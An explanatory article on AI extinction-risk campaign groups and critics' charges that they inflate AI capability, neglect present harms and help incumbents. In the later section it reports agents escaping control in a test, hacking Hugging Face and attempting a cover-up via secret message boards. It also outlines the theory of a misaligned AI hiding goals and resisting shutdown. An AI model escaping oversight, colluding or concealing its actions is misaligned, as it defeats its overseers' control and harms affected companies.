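# AI risk campaign websites and the criticism that they overstate AI's power and neglect present-day harms

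## The campaign websites and the four charges against them

AI risk campaign websites are the sites of nonprofit organisations that warn of catastrophes advanced artificial intelligence could cause, including human extinction. The sites host open letters, explanatory essays and forms for writing to legislators. Some of these groups are more than ten years old, but they reached a wide public only in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when two short texts drew signatures from famous scientists and technology executives. Critics answered that the campaigners overstated what AI can do and drew attention away from damage it already causes. Some added that the warnings served the interests of the companies building the technology.

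Campaigners often describe the danger as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Many people who work on such risks also hold some form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most, in present decisions. But someone who expects dangerous AI soon can fear it without being a longtermist. Campaigners appeal to both the far future and near-term danger. On its *About us* page, the Future of Life Institute speaks for people alive today and for "all the people who have yet to be born". In its *FAQ*, the protest group PauseAI compares humanity to passengers boarding an aeroplane whose engineers give it a 14% chance of crashing.

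The dispute is roughly between two communities. The AI safety community consists of researchers and campaigners concerned mainly with accidents, misuse and loss of control of advanced AI. The AI ethics community works mainly on bias, labour, surveillance, accountability and concentrated power. Its members tend to put present-day harms first, meaning damage that AI systems and their production already cause, such as discrimination, deepfakes, pollution and the exploitation of the low-paid workers who label training data. The two communities differ in emphasis, and many people work in both.

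### The organisations

The cosmologist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. It has the widest remit of the five groups described here because it also campaigns on biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its staff of more than twenty work mostly on policy, outreach and grants to outside researchers. FLI tells visitors that powerful technologies can go very well or very badly depending on how people manage them, and most often asks them to sign an open letter.

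The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is the closest to a research laboratory. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded it in San Francisco in 2022. Its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, lists technical papers as recent as September 2026, including a benchmark for AI agents that game their reward. On its *About us* page, CAIS calls AI safety "highly neglected" and reports that its computing cluster supports about twenty research labs. The site lists courses and fellowships for visitors who want to help.

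The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is by far the oldest of these groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, under another name, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky had concluded that such a system might not share human values, and the institute turned to alignment, the technical problem of making a very capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend. MIRI now says that these efforts failed, and that the only reasonable response is to "stop AI development altogether" until someone solves the problem. In *The Problem*, an essay for newcomers, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not act aggressively and soon. PauseAI is more guarded, reporting estimates by safety researchers that range from 2% to 97% and cautioning that people who choose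 such work probably already believe in the danger.

PauseAI began in Utrecht in May 2023, when Joep Meindertsma put his job running a software firm on hold to organise protests. According to its *About Us* page, the group first demonstrated outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and a year later it held coordinated protests in thirteen countries. PauseAI wants a treaty that halts the development of the most powerful general-purpose models until developers can prove them safe and the public has democratic control of them. Visitors to its website can join a march, post flyers or write to a politician. PauseAI says that it does not consider current models an existential threat, and that nearly all existing AI would stay legal under its proposal.

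ControlAI is a lobbying organisation that, according to its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, began in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It first campaigned against "responsible scaling", a policy that the leading AI companies favoured, under which a company sets its own conditions for building stronger models. ControlAI argued that this let the companies continue without limits. On its home page, *Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk*, the group reports briefing more than 300 lawmakers in four countries. It tells readers that superintelligent AI could arrive before 2030, that no method exists to control it, and that governments should prohibit it. Its page *What is AI Extinction Risk?* offers visitors a way to act "in less than 2 minutes".

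Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the five groups do not sell AI models, but they have ties to the industry. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, was working at DeepMind when FLI published its 2023 letter, and ControlAI's list of endorsers describes Hendrycks as an adviser to the AI developer xAI and the data supplier Scale. The groups also do not always mean the same thing by superintelligence. MIRI defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, while ControlAI defines it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. A system could meet MIRI's definition but not ControlAI's, so the two groups' forecasts of superintelligence may not be about the same thing.

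### The two texts of 2023

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to a pause quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic material, liability for harm from AI, and public funding for safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023)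 added that the letter did not call for a ban on AI research in general or on systems already in use.

FLI's argument rested on the claim that AI systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and on four questions. It asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear. The claim about capability was the one most open to a charge of hype, and FLI supported it with two papers from companies that had a product to sell, one by OpenAI about its own model and one by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

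FLI's letter cites both communities on the risks of AI. Its references include Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who objected to the letter. They had written at length about the environmental harm of large language models, but the letter doesn't mention energy, water or the workers who label data.

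More than 1,100 people had signed the petition by the first Tuesday night, according to *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. The total later passed 30,000. Early signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. Musk signed because he feared for humanity's survival, while Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent sceptic about language models, signed more out of worry about propaganda.

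On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." In a short preamble, CAIS acknowledges a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" and explains that the statement is meant to make the most severe ones easier to talk about. Bengio and Russell signed again. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak about the danger.

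The most discussed signatures on the extinction statement were those of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three had signed the pause letter, which would have interrupted their companies' main work, whereas the extinction statement required nothing specific of them. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety noted that leaders from Meta had not signed, and called it "crucial" to address the harms that people around the world were already feeling.

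CAIS and ControlAI have both described the statement in stronger terms than it uses. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside preventing nuclear war, not that the two dangers are equally large. But CAIS used the phrase "on Scale with Nuclear War" in the headline of its press release, and ControlAI wrote in its headline that top experts call AI an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". A person could sign the original sentence while thinking extinction quite unlikely, since even a small chance of it might deserve a government's attention.

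Later texts have been longer or more demanding. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario with specific dates in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. That September, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the institute's case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. FLI's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has about 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. In March 2026 FLI organised a Pro-Human AI Declaration, which deals extensively with jobs, liberty and concentrated power as well as survival. The American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, backed it.

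### The four charges

Critics often treat several complaints as one, so a single piece of evidence appears to prove or refute all of them. There are at least four complaints, and they need different tests.

The charge of **inflated capabilities** is that campaigners credit AI with more ability than it has, or than it will have by the dates they name. Benchmark results from 2023 are direct evidence about the claim that AI was becoming human-competitive that year. ControlAI's forecast that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 is harder to assess, though progress toward it already provides some evidence. MIRI's claim that superintelligence will probably kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like present methods is the hardest to assess, because no performance record can confirm or refute it in advance. Readers have to judge it by the argument and by how weaker systems behave.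 The charge is stronger if campaigners have mostly erred by predicting too much ability too soon, and weaker if the abilities they warned of have tended to arrive on time or early.

The charge of **crowding out present-day harms** is also called the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention or resources for present-day harms. Because the claim is causal, supporting it requires evidence that readers, journalists, funders or legislators gave less attention or resources to present-day harms than they would have without the warnings. A campaign page that ignores discrimination is not enough. Experiments can test the hypothesis on readers, and counts of news stories, grants and laws can test it less rigorously on institutions. If concern about both kinds of harm rises together, that counts against the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because concern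 about present-day harms might otherwise have risen faster.

Campaigners can point to some cooperation. FLI and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter in October 2023 on current and future harms, and PauseAI UK organised a march of around 300 people in London in February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a group that focuses on existing harms. These examples suggest a willingness to share a platform, but they do not show whether current or future harms received more attention.

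**Neglect of environmental and labour costs.** Anyone can check this charge by reading the sites. Campaigners often mention the jobs AI may destroy, as FLI did in the pause letter, but by "labour" the critics chiefly mean the people who label data and filter disturbing material for low pay. Pages that discuss electricity, water and working conditions in some depth would count against the charge. FLI's *About us* page mentions climate change once, as a problem that well-managed technology might "mitigate - or even halt". Campaigners can fairly reply that a group working on one danger need not cover all the others, though this reply is weaker for a site that presents itself as a general guide to the risks of AI.

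**Benefit to incumbents.** Critics describe two ways the companies already leading the AI market might gain. They argue that a warning that a product could overpower humanity also advertises the product, and that strict rules may cost newcomers more than large companies, making room for regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. A critic may allege that the companies intend these benefits or only that they receive them. PauseAI mainly disputes the claim about intent, arguing that scientists and activists raised the danger long before the companies did and that businesses normally play down the risks of what they sell. Even if that is right, a company can profit from an idea it did not invent. Lobbying records and data on who bears the cost of the laws that pass would be better evidence. The effect on incumbents also depends on what a campaign demands.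 A licensing scheme might protect them, whereas a six-month halt at the level of GPT-4 would have given OpenAI's rivals time to catch up, and a ban on superintelligence would outlaw what several of the largest companies say they are trying to build.

A critic can hold any one of these charges without the others. In a comment under the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Mark Alfano found an "embarrassing amount of AI-hype" in the pause letter and resented hearing it from people who build or fund such systems, but he thought regulating the technology was a great idea. Someone else might accept every forecast on MIRI's site and still believe that the warnings have helped OpenAI raise money. McKibben, who has campaigned on the climate for decades, also took the risk of extinction from AI seriously enough to sign the extinction statement.

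## What critics have written, from the 2023 pause letter to autumn 2026

### Two replies to the pause letter

FLI released the pause letter on 28 March 2023. Three days later, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* was the first item in the letter's reference list, published a rebuttal titled *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They objected that FLI had turned the discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to build products that profit a few. They also said synthetic media was spreading fast, repeating old forms of oppression and polluting the supply of information. Their third concern was that power was becoming concentrated in a few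 hands, which made social inequality worse.

The complaint that the letter addressed "none" of these harms is too strong for synthetic media, because the signatories had warned of propaganda and requested watermarks. But they treated it as something to prevent, while Gebru and colleagues thought it had already happened. The complaint is accurate about exploited workers. The three harms do not include environmental costs, although the 2021 paper had covered energy use and carbon emissions. Other critics did raise these costs. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* states that computing produces more emissions than aviation and that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of cooling water a day.

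Gebru and colleagues also objected to the letter's language, arguing that describing software as a mind leads readers to imagine a sentient being behind the text, trust the output of systems like ChatGPT too easily, and hold the machine responsible for what its makers did. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," the four wrote. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for their products' output. A smaller complaint was that FLI had listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, as if it had not yet hurt anyone.

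Gebru and colleagues agreed with parts of the letter. It called for watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021, and they shared its view that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI. They added that academics enjoying an "AI summer" funded by Silicon Valley should not make them either, and that gig workers, artists, immigrants facing automated border controls and the people who filter toxic output should have a say. They thought FLI's request that companies slow down left the public choosing only "how fast to run", when it could also choose what to build and for whom.

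In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, on their blog AI Snake Oil, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agreed with FLI that misinformation, labour and safety were among the main areas of AI risk. But they argued that FLI had picked the wrong version of each risk.

FLI feared automated propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that the hard part for propagandists is getting falsehoods in front of people, not writing them, and that no prominent campaign had yet used the capable open models already available. The two worried more about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems. The news site CNET, for example, had drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them.

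They expected AI to shift power from workers to companies without automating every job. Image generators already used artists' work without payment, and the workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT earned less than two dollars an hour. On safety, they warned that attackers could trick an AI assistant into leaking private data, shutting down systems or spreading a worm, and that existing models were vulnerable to this. They wrote that long-term worries had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from such problems, but gave no figures to support this.

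Kapoor and Narayanan also rejected the pause itself. They argued that it treats AI like nuclear weapons or human cloning, which governments can contain, even though language models cost far less to make and a compressed version of one of Meta's already ran on a 2020 laptop. They preferred product safety and consumer protection law, tailored to each use. They also said a pause would do nothing about models already on sale, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) conceded in its FAQ. Their containment argument holds for models already on thousands of laptops, which nobody can recall. It is weaker against FLI's proposal to delay training the next and largest models, because nobody was going to train a successor to GPT-4 on a laptop.

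### Criti-hype

Kapoor and Narayanan called the letter an example of criti-hype, a word coined by Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". A company makes a large claim for its product, a critic bases a warning on that claim, and journalists report the warning to people who would have discounted an advertisement. The critic looks like an opponent of the company but ends up promoting its product. On the page for Vice's podcast with Vinsel, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, the hosts write that people tell you these technologies could ruin us "when they're selling something".

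The pause letter repeated the claim that AI was becoming competitive with humans. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on exams written for people, such as the bar exam, but Kapoor and Narayanan thought such results were weak evidence of how useful the model would be at work.

Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender took this criticism further in the February 2024 issue of Scientific American. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they called much corporate research "junk science" because other scientists cannot reproduce it, trade secrecy hides the details, and the tests do not measure what they are supposed to. Their examples were the two papers FLI had cited, one from OpenAI and one from Microsoft. OpenAI said its systems could solve problems absent from their training data but would not describe the data, so nobody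 could check the claim. Hanna and Bender argued that by citing these papers, campaigners drew regulators' attention towards a fantasy of all-powerful machines and away from wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and software that helps employers underpay their staff.

This is a good complaint about the evidence behind the pause letter. It does not apply to the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, which Hanna and Bender also attacked, because that statement is a single sentence that cites no papers and relies on the reputations of the people who signed it. Hanna and Bender also claimed much more than they needed to in order to show that the corporate tests of 2023 were unreliable. They maintained that language models have no ability to reason and resemble "enormous Magic 8 Balls", the toy that gives stock answers to any question.

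The charge of criti-hype also depends on the claim being inflated. If a model can do what its maker says, a critic who repeats the claim is passing on information, even if the publicity benefits the company. Critics of present-day harms can repeat inflated claims too. For example, someone who condemns a hiring program for its uncanny ability to read character has accepted the vendor's marketing claims.

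Inflated claims about AI can also do harm without distracting anyone from present-day problems. Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, connects overstated capability with the use of AI in war and health care before it is ready. Gebru and colleagues had made a similar point about trust in chatbots. For example, a patient could be harmed by following an AI's wrong diagnosis because hype made the system seem reliable, even if legislators were paying full attention to medical AI.

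### The extinction statement, *Nature* and AlgorithmWatch

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the Center for AI Safety's statement on the day it appeared, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They accepted that a future AI might wipe out humanity and that the advances of 2023 had perhaps made this more likely. Their position was milder than Narayanan's two months earlier, when he and Kapoor wrote of "fever dreams about AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

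The three argued that the risk did not deserve to be a global priority, because a priority has to be urgent as well as important. If existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they wrote, the executives among the signatories should shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should call for the systems' elimination. If the danger still depends on a scientific advance that nobody can predict, they argued, inequality and the abuse of AI by governments and companies should come first, because people can already work on them.

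The dilemma is awkward for an executive who signed and then kept building AI. It is weaker against MIRI, which wants to halt development of AI that could lead to superintelligence. The second half also assumes that the danger is far off, which ControlAI would reject because it thinks superintelligence could arrive before 2030. Neither half covers a danger that is some years away but would take all of those years to prepare for.

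Lazar and his co-authors also made an argument that does not depend on dates. They said a malicious or careless person with an AI's help could probably do anything a rogue AI might do, and do it sooner. They thought a focus on rogue machines could increase this risk, since the industry leaders who had signed were proposing rules that would strengthen their own hold on the technology.

A month later, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Nature (2023) argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to develop one, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute in New York, told the journal that the industry's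 letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

Critics often cite the *Nature* editorial and the essay by Lazar and colleagues for the same conclusion, but the two pieces differ on how the warnings would affect the law. *Nature* feared that they would lead to too little regulation, while Lazar and colleagues feared regulation that suited the largest companies. Both could happen, in different countries or at different times, but evidence for one doesn't support the other.

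In a direct reply to the editorial, *Nature and the Machines*, the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly (2023) accused the journal of a serious failure of judgement because it had not considered what would follow if it were wrong. They argued that we expect influential people to weigh the consequences of error, and that the world's leading scientific journal is influential, especially while there is no robust global regulation of AI. Their argument is strong if taking the risk seriously does little harm. *Nature*'s two reasons were meant to show that it does considerable harm, so the disagreement is about how much, which neither side measured. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on an economics blog with little sympathy for what it called "AGI Doomster Twitter", also complained that the editorial dismissed the risk without engaging with it.

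In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August essay in Time, Brauner and Chan (2023) made the conciliatory argument that doomsday risks are no reason to stop talking about present harms. They pointed out that more than 100 AI professors had signed the extinction statement. This partly answers the complaint that executives dominate the debate, though the professors are still a narrow group by the standards of Gebru and colleagues.

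The most philosophical of the critical texts is *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group. In it, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously and accept that future people matter. But they find three faults in the reasoning that longtermists have built on this, and in that of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and calculation.

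The first fault is technological determinism. Many writers on AI treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to align it, when societies could still ask whether they want it at all. The second is false precision. Expected-value reasoning multiplies the probability of an outcome by its value. If the value includes trillions of possible future lives, even a 1% chance of losing them outweighs any present concern. But the 1% is somebody's opinion about an unprecedented event, not an observed frequency. The last is an illusion of neutrality. A focus on extinction looks impartial because everyone agrees that extinction is bad, yet it pushes aside dignity and justice because nobody can put a number on them.

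Müller and Spielkamp add that the calculations may miss how some present-day harms indirectly increase existential risk. Human rights violations, for example, could erode democracy, and a weakened democracy could fail to coordinate against an existential threat.

They name the Future of Life Institute and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as influential organisations in this tradition, but some of their objections fit the campaigners better than others. A group that wants a treaty to prevent superintelligence does not think it inevitable. The determinism is easier to find among executives who say that a rival will build it if they don't. The campaigners' argument also doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people. If one accepts the 14% in PauseAI's comparison with a crashing aeroplane, the expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive exceed a billion. The charge of false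 precision does apply to the campaigners, because the 14% is also an opinion.

### After Jacob Coxon's resignation

The next large wave of criticism came in September 2026, after a summer of AI incidents. In late July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes a 91-page report by outside researchers, who found that about 1,200 agents had taken part and had planned the attack and an attempted cover-up on secret message boards they had built. Anthropic and Meta disclosed smaller incidents.

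On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, though not fake. He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

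The software developer who blogs as paddo (2026) wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon's thread drew 169 million views within five days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. By mid-month, Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were all urging a slowdown.

Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), in Jacobin, belongs to the tradition of criti-hype, but he also tries to show what is wrong with the theory of AI danger, which he traces to Nick Bostrom. According to that theory, a system can become very capable without acquiring good goals, and training may leave it with a goal that its makers did not intend. It would then have a reason to hide that goal, avoid being switched off and gather resources until it could act against people.

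Seymour argues that the fear of superintelligence slips from a harmless sense of the word "goal" to an alarming one. He says a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, and describes it as a fixed function that runs when someone uses it, with no inner life and no active persistence over time. Researchers may speak as if it wanted things because this predicts its behaviour well, an approach philosophers call the intentional stance. But Seymour holds that a goal in that sense is only a regular pattern in the output, an effect of the engineering that cannot become a cause and produce further goals such as self-preservation.

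This argument is weak because the danger depends on what a system does, whatever the right account of its goals. A faulty thermostat can overheat a house without wanting to. If a system regularly takes the steps a goal-seeking agent would take, including steps nobody asked for, it will do the same damage with or without an inner life. The 1,200 agents that attacked Hugging Face did take such steps, and the comparison to Magic 8 Balls fits that behavior poorly. Their message boards also gave them a shared record to work from, which supplies some of the persistence Seymour finds missing in a model. Seymour has a better case against the later stages of the story, where a misaligned system somehow ends up killing everyone, because hacking a company falls far short of that.

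Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. The "sales pitch" of the title is therefore a claim about effect, that a technology which could destroy us all also seems to deserve a huge share of society's money. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the same point more carefully. Coxon had insisted that the warning was "not a marketing stunt", and Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, answers that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, whatever its author intends. Serazio examined more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, so if warnings of doom help sell AI, they probably appeal to investors more than to customers.

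In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) sets aside what the executives believe and argues that their warnings are conveniently timed. She writes that the calls for a slowdown came as Americans of different political views were uniting against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms, and that talk of extinction offered a way to avoid both subjects. Lennard also mentions that AI stocks had fallen during the latest "doom cycle". A few days of share prices prove little, but a fall is not what one would expect if the warnings were a successful sales pitch.

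The British science writer Philip Ball focuses more on the journalists. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) says he thinks Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but he is dismayed that interviewers did not press them. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to the summer's hacking incident, and nobody asked Hubinger where the 10% figure came from. Both questions would be fair even if the danger were real.

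Ball also revives the 2023 complaint about misplaced accountability and applies it to an actual case, in which newspapers reported that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not the Margaret Mitchell of the Stochastic Parrots paper), who observed that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. Its operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been watching. This makes OpenAI responsible, as Gebru and colleagues would have said. But the model still found the gap and used it, and someone who fears loss of control would find the same facts worrying, since companies will keep making such mistakes as the models improve.

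The campaign group Pull the Plug, which had marched with PauseAI UK in February, published its own attack on the insiders, *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026). Jones uses "criti-hype" to mean hyperbolic self-criticism by the technology industry, a narrower definition than Vinsel's that would not cover FLI. He complains that journalists repeat the insiders' round numbers without asking for evidence, and that the public, after so many alarms, no longer knows what to believe. His claim that none of the earlier warnings has come true, including those about loss of control, is hard to defend after the summer of 2026. But he calls the existential threat "very real", giving the examples of rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure, and fears that exaggeration will stop people from taking it seriously.

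In late November 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker discussed the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

### Company executives and independent campaigners

The 2026 articles are mostly about people who work for AI companies, and some of their arguments apply only to them. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport accuses the companies of "doom trolling" and imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, while insisting that it can do nothing so long as less cautious carmakers exist. The announcement is absurd because Ford makes the trucks, whereas a consumer group that gave the same warning would be doing its job. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport again criticizes people who build AI, arguing that those who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race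 will care less about the damage they do on the way. He cites OpenAI's "reckless" experiments that summer as an example.

Other writers treat the two groups as one. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, presents extinction by AI as a story the industry imposed on the public. Yet he lists Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares among its earlier sources, none of whom has an AI model to sell. Lennard includes the Center for AI Safety's statement in a history of "Silicon Valley talk", though she notes that academics also signed it.

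It is easy to confuse campaigners with the AI industry. Executives signed the extinction statement, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported in 2023 that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI. But FLI has also criticized the industry. When the proposed six-month pause period ended without a pause, its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) attacked AI corporations for "recklessly rushing" ahead. The charges of hypocrisy and self-interested salesmanship apply mainly to the executives. The complaints about repeating industry hype, using misleading language and neglecting present-day harms also apply to independent campaigners, and Gebru and colleagues, and Kapoor and Narayanan, made those complaints against FLI.

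On the American left, where much of the criticism comes from, opinion divided in September 2026. Eight days before Seymour's article, Jacobin had published Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats the existential risks as real and proposes managing them by taking on the industry's concentrated power. Futrelle, in The Nation, told readers to be afraid and urged aggressive regulation. In *The left is missing out on AI*, the newsletter Transformer had complained more broadly that the left was leaving the debate to the right by refusing to engage seriously with the technology.

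Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, issued the statement *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* in 2026. In it, the group's director, Evan Greer, said that nobody can really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires" say, but that people should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. These two claims are in tension, and Greer's answer was that lawmakers should listen to independent experts, civil society and the communities most affected. She wanted Congress to hold companies accountable for harm they had already done and to prevent future harm, whether from people using AI to kill each other or from swarms of AI agents. She also wanted it to avoid undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest companies, the outcome Kapoor and Narayanan had feared from the pause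 letter.

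## The distraction argument and the reply from neglectedness and tractability

Brauner and Chan, who had helped collect signatures for the extinction statement, wrote in TIME that the complaint they heard most often was that the statement distracted people from present-day harms. Critics usually made this complaint in a sentence or two and didn't explain how the distraction would happen. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues tried to supply the missing steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). They drew on the *Nature* editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and a news report quoting Timnit Gebru and others, and they did not claim that any one critic holds the whole argument. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which is on the side accused of causing the distraction.

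### Two premises and four alleged effects

The distraction argument has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today. The conclusion that it does distract follows logically, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny a premise. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present-day harms.

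Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. They suggest a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT's success would have raised both investment and worry. They add that more investment could fund work on current problems as well as future ones. Their argument is a good reply to the claim that the warnings caused the boom, but a weaker one to the claim that they contributed to a boom already under way.

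AI executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the extinction statement. Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives have long dominated policy debates about their own industries, including tobacco and energy, usually while playing down the risks. They conclude that AI executives probably owe their prominence to existing wealth and power. They accept that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from current harms, but say companies in most industries do it, with or without talk of extinction. The comparison with tobacco explains why people listen to AI executives, but not why these executives, unlike those in tobacco, talk about the risk so much.

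The paper contains little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That July, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, which suggests that the company wanted less discussion of harms in general. Swoboda and colleagues concede that companies could cause some distraction if they spoke only of systems that do not exist and openly dismissed current harms. They think this would be risky, because frightened legislators might regulate the companies sooner. Pichai's response is weak evidence of which subjects companies raise with legislators when they have a choice, though, because the embarrassment was already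 public.

As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues allow that a law could distract from present harms if it applied only once AI reached some future level of ability, but they do not see politicians taking that approach. The veto shows that the warnings did not persuade Newsom, but it is less reassuring than they suggest, because California's legislators had already spent time on the bill.

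Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that the four effects, if real, would amount to a distraction, because attention to one problem need not reduce attention to another. Some conflicts may be unavoidable. A person worried about bias might want developers to remove prejudiced and abusive content from the training data, while a person worried about extinction might think this would not reduce that risk. Swoboda and colleagues therefore accept "some" distraction but call the general claim "largely unsupported", since attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown. However, it might have grown faster without the warnings.

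### Finite attention

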